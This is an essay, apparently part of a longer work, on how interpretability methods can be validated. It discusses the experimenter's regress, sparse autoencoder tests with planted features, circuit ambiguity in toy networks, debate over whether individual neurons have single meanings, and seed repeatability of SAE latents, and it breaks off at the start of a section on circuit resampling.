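The sociologist Harry Collins thought that scientists at the edge of knowledge could not establish by experiment alone whether their instruments worked. His main case in *Changing Order* (1985) is the search for gravitational waves. Around 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with heavy aluminium bars, which a passing wave should make vibrate very faintly. Other groups built bars and found nothing. Either there were no waves to find or the other detectors were poor. To tell which, physicists needed to know whether a good detector would find waves, but they could learn that only by using a detector they already knew was good. Collins called this the experimenter's regress, and concluded that physicists had ended the dispute by negotiating over whose work to trust.

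Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that they had better grounds than that. An experimenter can feed a surrogate signal, a pulse of known energy, into the bar and see whether the apparatus detects it. Weber's critics did this, and their method of analysing the data detected the pulses far better than his. Weber also claimed to have found matching signals in recordings from his bar and another laboratory's, but a mix-up over time zones meant that the recordings were made about four hours apart, so his procedure had produced a false positive.

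Weber objected to the calibration, arguing that real waves might not look like the injected pulses and that his own analysis might suit them better. Collins makes the same point more generally, that a surrogate is only as good as its resemblance to the unknown signal. The critics responded by also running their own data through Weber's type of analysis, looking for longer pulses, and still found nothing.

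A planted feature is a surrogate signal for an interpretability tool. If researchers plant only features that are straight directions in activation space, they learn how well the tool finds straight directions. The result carries over to a real language model only to the extent that the model's own features are also straight directions. The sensible response is to vary the form of the signal, as Weber's critics did, and see whether the verdict changes.

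### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the circle still matters in a network small enough to examine completely, where the right explanation might be expected to be plain. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense by the field's own criteria.

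Their first network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs, A or B, is true. One way to compute XOR is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and another is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". Both give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so an explanation has to specify which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

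The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they tested the possible sub-networks by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way of reading the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that fitted the activations. A neuron can have more than one reading. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on, and 1 when both are. It reads as an OR gate if the cutoff between "false" and "true" is 0.25, and as an AND gate if the cutoff is 0.75. The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all.

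The algorithm-first search started from two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. Activation patching then tested whether intervening on each group changed the output as the algorithm predicted. In all, 159 assignments of steps to neurons passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So interventions could not identify a single explanation of this network either.

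As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the ambiguity, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

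Some of these explanations pass only because the criteria are lenient. A sub-network that can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed may not be what the intact network relies on. If a network has two redundant routes to the answer, each passes on its own, although the correct explanation would include both. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. That would rule out some candidates, but it would not obviously settle cases like the neuron above, which appears in both explanations with different interpretations. They also accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

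Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know what a network will do after a change can accept several explanations as long as they agree about the change. For that purpose, the right test of a circuit-finding tool is whether its circuits correctly predict the effects of new inputs and interventions. A researcher who wants the tool to recover the mechanism must first show that the reference circuit is the only one that fits. Otherwise, the test could penalize a tool for returning a different circuit that is just as good.

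### A different dictionary at every size

For SAEs, the corresponding hope was that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) wrote that this would require a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and also used two of the Gemma Scope SAEs.

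They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it worsens the reconstruction, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Between the two smallest SAEs, latents whose directions were unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, and close matches tended to worsen it. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing like it. On text where that latent fired, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. So the smaller SAE lacked information about that phrase, in addition to being less precise in general.

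Larger dictionaries fill such gaps but can merge separate features into combinations. For example, suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes a blue square with two active latents. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Because training penalises active latents, it favours the nine-latent dictionary, even though the network may keep colour and shape separate.

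Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. From 49,152 latents it learned 2,304 "meta-latents", and it represented each original latent with about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model chose the matching latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

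This is good evidence that many latents have parts a person can name, but weaker evidence that the network represents Einstein by combining those parts. The meta-latents reproduced only about 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions. Also, a network with a single unit for Einstein might well give it a direction close to those of other scientists, which would produce a similar breakdown.

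SAE dictionaries are also not unique. Each size gives a different dictionary, and two SAEs of the same size can differ if they start training from different random numbers. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and advise people to try several sizes and keep the one that works best for the task. An SAE is then better understood as a description at a chosen level of detail than as a definitive list of what is in the model. Its users should test it on the intended task, such as removing one concept from a model without disturbing others. Tests with planted features also need a rule, set beforehand, for scoring compounds, such as whether an SAE succeeds if it returns "blue square" when "blue" and "square" were planted.

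### Were the neurons readable all along?

SAEs exist because researchers had given up on reading single neurons. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that they gave up too soon. Cammarata had helped to establish that pessimistic view and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In extracts quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Cammarata lists several reasons why a neuron might seem to respond to unrelated things. The researcher's tools or explanation may be poor, or the network may have learned badly. Superposition comes last on the list, and Cammarata now thinks it explains little of what people saw.

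The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now interprets it as detecting V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further examples matter more than the label because they could have shown it to be wrong. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata later revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V in common.

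Other neurons respond to text with no single shape or topic in common. Cammarata proposes that these form through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words, but a person looking at the raw text would have thought the neuron responded to unrelated things. A commenter on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had made a similar point with an imaginary entropy meter. Someone without the concept of entropy would see the reading rise when things get warmer and when two gases mix, and conclude that the meter measures two unrelated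 things.

Neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, can take positive or negative values, and each of a neuron's two sides is called a "pole". A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative can therefore still count as two poles with one main function each. Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the model that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with small offshoots, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata also mentions similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters and promises a companion paper with the details.

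Attention focused on the comparison with 2023, when a project Cammarata ran at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not compare like with like, and the two figures do come from different models. For GPT-2 XL itself, the new figure is about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. There is more uncertainty about what counts as one main meaning.

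In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-authored Leask's study, calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. This objection is hard to dismiss, because someone looking for one idea behind a set of examples can usually find something. How much the 90 percent figure means depends on how often the same auditors would report one main job for a random blend of neurons, which has none.

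Other studies partly support each side. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that standard measures of superposition count shared words as packed concepts. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both lenders and rivers may be responding to the word itself, so those measures can overstate how much packing there is. *NeuronScope* (2026) supports the other side. It describes a system of AI agents that sorts whatever activates a neuron into clusters of meaning, such as one for causation and another for the use of prepositions in the same neuron, though a system built to split meanings will tend to find several. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, is harder to reconcile with Cammarata's view. Using SAEs on the same network as the cat and car neuron, Gorton found curve detectors that were not apparent from any individual neuron and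 that filled gaps in the known set.

If Cammarata is right, the problem becomes much less circular. The network's design fixes which neurons there are (307,200 in GPT-2 XL), so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size and only need to test the description of each neuron. A good description should predict how strongly the neuron fires on new inputs, including near misses like the dobermann. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata also calls monosemanticity, the property of having a single meaning, "almost the wrong question" and proposes asking what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. Researchers would have to check descriptions of that kind by changing the neuron and observing the effects downstream.

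A fixed list of parts does not guarantee a single account of how they work together. Méloux and colleagues could list every neuron in their networks and still found more than one explanation of how the networks worked. Nanda worries that even accurate labels for individual neurons would not reveal what the neurons do in combination. In the Hindustan Times article's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Nanda therefore thinks a tool also has to show how much of the model's behaviour its descriptions leave unexplained.

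## Do sparse autoencoders recover features that were planted?

Suppose a researcher plants two features at right angles, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), and makes them always fire together at strength 1. Every activation is then either (0, 0) or (1, 1). An SAE can reproduce both perfectly with a single latent that has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and fires at 1.41. The sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total latent activation, is then 1.41λ instead of the 2λ it would be with a separate latent for each feature, so training favours the single latent. But that latent's cosine similarity with each planted feature is only 0.71, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. At a recovery threshold of 0.8, the SAE has recovered neither feature.

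No training method could do better with these data, because nothing in them shows that there were two features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions under which data determine the features, even when features outnumber dimensions. One condition is that each input contains only a few features. The theorem identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data, and in this example that set has one member. A fair test therefore needs features that sometimes fire separately.

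### How the test works

The researcher chooses the feature directions, usually at random, and decides how often and how strongly each feature fires. To make one activation, the researcher draws which features are on, multiplies each one's direction by its strength, and adds up the results. After producing millions of activations in this way, the researcher trains an SAE on the activations alone. The planted directions come back in only at the end, when the researcher looks for the latent closest to each one:

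recovery(fᵢ) = largest value over j of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

Studies usually report the share of planted features that a latent matches with a cosine similarity above some cut-off. A cut-off of 0.8 allows a latent to point up to 37 degrees away from its feature, but a match that close almost never happens by chance in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

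### Three features out of 3,200

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension. Earlier tests had typically used about two. Each feature had a 0.625 percent chance of being on, so about 20 were on in each activation. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, settings that no user of a real model could know to choose.

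The researchers compared four designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the k strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch, so some inputs get more than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries, in which a small group of latents must reconstruct the activation alone, as must each larger group that contains it.

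BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders each reconstructed about two thirds of the variation in the activations (an explained variance of about 0.67), but they recovered almost none of the planted features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9 percent.

The features in these data overlapped unusually heavily. With 20 features on, their chance overlaps add up to nearly 0.5 along the direction of a typical feature that is off, so dozens of absent features look about as strong as a present one. The same rough estimate gives 0.26 for 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Google's Gemma-2-2B. In this respect, the planted features were probably harder to find than a real model's. Still, TopK found nearly all of them in the same data, so the features were recoverable and the other three designs missed them.

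Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its rigid limit, which leaves training less room to settle on some other description, but that would help only if the limit is about right. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained TopK SAEs on a toy network that had packed 22 features into eight dimensions, with a cut-off of 0.9 for recovery. The SAEs recovered all 22 features with k set to 4 but only 11 percent with k set to 13. Reconstruction error was about 30 times smaller at k = 13, so choosing k by reconstruction would have picked the worst dictionary. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Bal retrained the k = 13 SAE with stricter control over the order of the arithmetic, it recovered 18 of the 22 features, and such a small change does not obviously explain such a large difference.

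Real features also differ in how common they are. In a second version of their test, Korznikov and colleagues varied the frequencies, so that the most common feature appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. About 20 features were still active at a time. All four designs now explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

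An SAE can reconstruct activations decently while recovering the planted features so poorly because some features fire far more often than others. The most common 9 percent of these features account for about 59 percent of all firings, and the most common 43 percent for nearly 99 percent. Learning the rest would improve reconstruction only a little. An SAE is therefore most likely to miss the features that a model rarely represents, even when those are the ones a researcher wants to find.

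### Partly random SAEs on real activations

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs with partly random latents would score worse than ordinary ones on the usual tests.

Each SAE latent has encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and decoder weights, which are the direction it adds to the reconstruction. (The small examples so far have used one direction for both.) The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the "frozen decoder" version, the decoder directions are random and never change. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder weights are random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its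 starting value.

For interpretability, a language model described each latent based on the texts that activated it most. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the latent. Half of those texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5. For probing, the researchers picked the single latent that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified new examples. For editing, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language as French.

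On interpretability, the ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The other results for this design, from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs, but this compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons do not show that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

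The baselines are also less random than they sound. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen latent being able to turn all the way to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But it can turn part of the way. A latent that starts at a random direction r, at right angles to a feature f, may move to

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

which has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the feature. In 2,304 dimensions, where random directions have a typical cosine of 0.02, a cosine of 0.6 means that the latent has learned a good deal. The frozen decoder, similarly, leaves the encoder free to learn when to fire, and interpretability and probing depend only on firing. For those tests the frozen encoder is the more telling control, and just 30 percent or so of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

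These results show that an SAE can score well on the usual tests without any latent pointing along a true feature, not that SAEs learn nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found something similar when the language model itself had random weights. Korznikov and colleagues say that they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs as such. TopK's large advantage on planted features also did not carry over to real activations, where its handicapped versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

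### Planting features that are related to one another

Korznikov and colleagues made every feature independent of the others, but in language some features imply others, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard synthetic dataset with such relations. It represents features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active child at a time. The dataset also has weaker correlations between features, and its most common features are active hundreds of times as often as its rarest.

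The benchmark has two main scores based on the planted answer. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) concerns directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature, chosen so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and averages the cosines of the pairs. The F1 score concerns firing, and treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

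A latent's precision is the share of its firings that occur when the feature is present, and its recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires.

A latent can have the right direction and still be a poor detector. Suppose "dog" is the direction (1, 0) and "retriever" is (0, 1). A retriever is also a dog, so its activation is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent along (1, 0) and another along (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct any dog perfectly with one active latent. The first latent matches "dog" with a cosine of 1, but it doesn't activate on retrievers because the second latent reconstructs them. If 40 percent of the dogs are retrievers, the "dog" latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. Chanin had named this pattern feature absorption in earlier work on real language models, where a researcher who relied on such a latent would wrongly conclude that some texts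 were not about dogs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs, with five runs at each setting. Matryoshka SAEs scored best at recovering both the features' directions and when they fired, though their reconstructions were poor. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while supervised probes trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained information that a linear classifier could extract but the SAEs did not fully recover. Allowing more latents to fire raised recall and lowered precision.

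Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, gave the best reconstructions but scored poorly on recovering the planted features. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose while their feature scores fell. Judged by reconstruction alone, this would have looked like progress, but the more flexible encoder had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

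The SAEs in the benchmark have 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect any SAE to have fewer latents than a real model has features. The MCC averages over the pairs, so even a perfect score would leave 12,288 features without a latent. Rankings can also depend on how people train the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark, including TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested. Matryoshka came last, with an average best cosine of 0.31 to 0.38, against 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. The two groups used different training settings and somewhat different scores, so neither ranking is settled. Both groups found that an SAE can reconstruct well while recovering features poorly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has since used the benchmark's two scores to check other measures of SAE quality.

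### Directions that match but never fire

Bal tested whether recovered latents also affect the network's output. For each of the 22 features in the toy network, Bal intervened in two ways on the latent whose direction was closest to the feature's. Bal ablated the latent, setting it to zero on inputs that contain the feature, to see whether the network's output for that feature dropped. Bal also steered with the latent, switching it on for inputs without the feature, to see whether that output rose.

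In the well-trained SAE, ablating a matched latent typically changed the output for its own feature more than 100 times as much as the average output for the others. But two of the 22 matched latents, despite cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired in 500 samples containing their feature, so ablating them changed nothing. In the retrained k = 13 SAE, 3 of the 18 recovered features had the same problem. Bal writes in the abstract that up to 77 percent of features passing the cut-off were inert, but that figure refers to 17 of the 22 best matches in an earlier k = 13 SAE, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the cut-off.

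The near-perfect matches that never fire arise because the toy network saved space by storing some features as exact opposites, such as f at (1, 0) and g at (−1, 0). The SAE learned one latent for the shared axis, pointing along f. Bal's recovery score ignores the sign of the cosine, so this latent counts as a perfect match for both features. It fires when f is on, but when g is on, its match with the input is negative, and the encoder turns negative values into zero. The latent is therefore useless for monitoring g, but it steers g very effectively, because pushing it in the negative direction raises the output for g.

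This problem is partly due to scoring. Korznikov and colleagues kept the sign of the cosine, so their test would have counted g as missed. The MCC in SynthSAEBench ignores the sign, but this matters little because random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never near-opposites. Where opposites are possible, checking whether the matched latent fires when the feature is present takes only one extra step.

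Bal also tried a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts defined by short lists of prompts. This model had no planted directions, so Bal estimated each concept's direction from the difference in average activation between prompts with and without it, and lowered the cut-off to 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven latents never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.

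Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied a related gap in larger models. People often find a latent by noticing that it is active when a behaviour occurs, then intervene on it to change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that this evidence does not, in general, determine what the intervention will do. The prompts used to find the latent show how the output varies across naturally occurring activations, but an intervention can push the activation in a direction that those prompts did not cover.

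In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent ranked first by a standard statistical method barely changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results were consistent with it. Across four combinations of model and SAE, predictions from a linear probe got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17 to 35 percent of cases, partly because the probe uses only the last token and so predicts no change for latents that fire earlier. Predictions from the gradient, which is the model's sensitivity to a small change in the activation, were right in 91 to 97 percent of cases.

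### A reference dictionary for a real task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) offers a compromise between testing on synthetic data and testing on real models. It uses a task that GPT-2 Small performs and that other researchers had already analysed closely. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that three facts about the prompt matter inside the model: which name appears once, which appears twice, and which of them comes first.

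Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary for these facts directly from labelled prompts. The direction for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. They then approximated each activation as

x ≈ average + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

Replacing the real activations with these approximations largely preserved the model's performance on the task. To make the model act as if the single name were John instead of Mary, the researchers subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for John. They judged this edit by comparing its effect with that of inserting the activation from a prompt that contained the other name.

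An SAE might represent the same information with different latents, so Makelov and colleagues did not require its latents to match their directions. They let the SAE remove or add a total of two latents and compared the resulting prediction with the benchmark. They also measured how much of the activation the edit replaced. Without this check, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could score well by replacing the whole activation.

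SAEs of the original design were markedly worse than the labelled dictionary at these edits, and worse still when trained on ordinary web text, which is closer to how people use SAEs in practice. Two newer designs, gated and especially TopK SAEs, came close to the dictionary when the researchers trained them on activations from this task. They did better when the researchers picked the best latents for each edit than when they picked latents by what they seemed to mean. The TopK runs used three active latents, matching the number of facts, and again a user facing an unfamiliar task would not know to choose that setting.

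Makelov and colleagues also tried an SAE with a frozen random decoder, and it was significantly worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues found a smaller performance drop, and none for the soft-frozen version. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, a trained mask chooses which latents to swap, whereas Makelov and colleagues limited edits to two latents. Random directions can produce almost any change when many are combined, so a strict limit on the number of latents better tests whether each one means something.

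The labelled dictionary is a reference, not ground truth, because the researchers decided which three facts to look for. The method works on tasks with rigid templates that someone has already analysed. The method can show that an SAE does worse than a known alternative, but not what the SAE should have found on a task that nobody understands.

### Do synthetic data assume the answer?

All the features planted so far have been straight directions, the form SAEs assume features take, so the tests are open to Weber's objection that the real signal may look different from the planted one.

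Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark sets a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold perfectly is very unlikely to succeed when they hold only roughly. They add that people often blame SAE failures on real models on the assumption about directions, which can't explain the failures here. This is a good defence of the failures as evidence, provided the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic setting would only be harder than theirs, but the crowding in 100 dimensions suggests otherwise. This criticism applies less to SynthSAEBench, because its designers estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

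Too little training can also cause failures. Bal trained a toy network in which every feature was absent from 99 percent of inputs. After 1,500 steps, about 82 percent of the features were sharing dimensions, although the network had enough room to give each its own. The result disappeared when training ran for 8,000 steps. Rare features take longer to learn because they appear in few batches, and SAEs may miss some rare features for the same reason.

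The lower-bound argument does not help when an SAE passes the test. TopK's 99.9 percent result shows that it can find independent, equally common directions when its settings match the data, but not that a language model's features are like that. The benchmark's data do reproduce several patterns seen with real models, such as the good features and poor reconstructions of Matryoshka SAEs, which is some evidence of resemblance. But different causes can produce the same pattern, as with Dryden's two airship predictions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list unknown properties of real networks as the most important limitation of their benchmark.

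Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what each SAE design assumes about the shape of concepts, then built synthetic data that broke those assumptions. A JumpReLU latent fires for everything beyond a threshold along its encoder direction. If a strength of 1 along some direction means one thing and a strength of 3 means another, any latent that fires at 1 but not at 0 will also fire at 3, so no single latent can pick out the weaker meaning. TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts need only one direction and others need several. The SAEs missed the concepts that broke their assumptions, and Hindupur and colleagues found similar gaps in experiments on real activations.

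Some features of real models seem to have such shapes. The days of the week, for example, appear to lie on a circle in a plane, though Shi and colleagues note that correlated one-dimensional features could produce the same pattern. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests that if the circle is real, an SAE can capture it with a group of latents that together span the plane. A test that looked for one latent per day would then count the SAE as a failure, even if the group had preserved the circle.

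A researcher can avoid choosing the shape by training a behaviour into a whole language model and letting training determine how the network represents it. But then the researcher knows only the behaviour, not which directions an SAE should find.

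## Do readings repeat, and do they vanish when there is nothing to find?

Repeatability tests and null controls don't need a known list of features, so researchers can apply them to tools built for real language models.

### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If SAEs find features that the language model really has, changing the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

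The researchers paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one by cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of latents qualified. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

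In a typical one of the nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted when it fired with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The closest latent in the second SAE was unrelated and fired on word fragments, so whether a researcher found the citation latent depended on the seed.

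Repeatability also depends on the SAE's design. SAEs with the standard penalty on activation agreed with one another more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small standard SAEs had found overlaps above 90 percent. Yet TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of the planted features in Korznikov's first test, so success on synthetic data does not guarantee repeatability on real activations. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the makers of Gemma Scope that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so part of any agreement between them may come from their shared starting point.

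Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, took each latent in one SAE, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent had a match in 75 percent of them. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable latents fired less often, and removing them worsened the SAE's reconstructions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for the rarer firing.

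Although the unstable latents differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Suppose a region has three dimensions, and one SAE describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another SAE might use

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The second SAE's directions are also at right angles to one another and span the same space as the first set, but the highest cosine between any of them and a direction in the first set is 0.67. No latent therefore has a match if the cut-off is 0.7, but every latent has one if it is 0.65. In this example, a claim about the whole space could still hold after a change of seed, but a claim about a single latent would not.

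Repeatability also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's definition of shared latents, a BatchTopK SAE shared 2.2 percent of its latents with the reference at 5 million activations and 28.9 percent at 50 million. For a standard SAE, the share rose from 28.4 to 47.3 percent. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so a researcher using reconstruction to decide when to stop training would have stopped while most of the dictionary was still changing.

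Even these overlaps may be inflated. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, and SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less.

A latent can also behave inconsistently within a single SAE. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model some texts that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. They tested a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

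The new texts do not seem to have caused the failures. In a blind comparison, people judged 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its usual examples, against 83 percent for genuine examples. So a latent whose top texts are all harmful requests may still miss many harmful requests. The rate across the whole dictionary is uncertain because the researchers had to leave out most latents, which either fired too rarely or stopped firing when their example texts were shortened.

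### Resampling the prompts behind a circuit

Researchers who want to know how a network performs a task often look for a circuit, the small set of connections that matter most for it. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, but a circuit usually has to cover many prompts. To score one connection, or edge, the researcher patches in its signal from an altered prompt:

score = output with the edge altered − normal output

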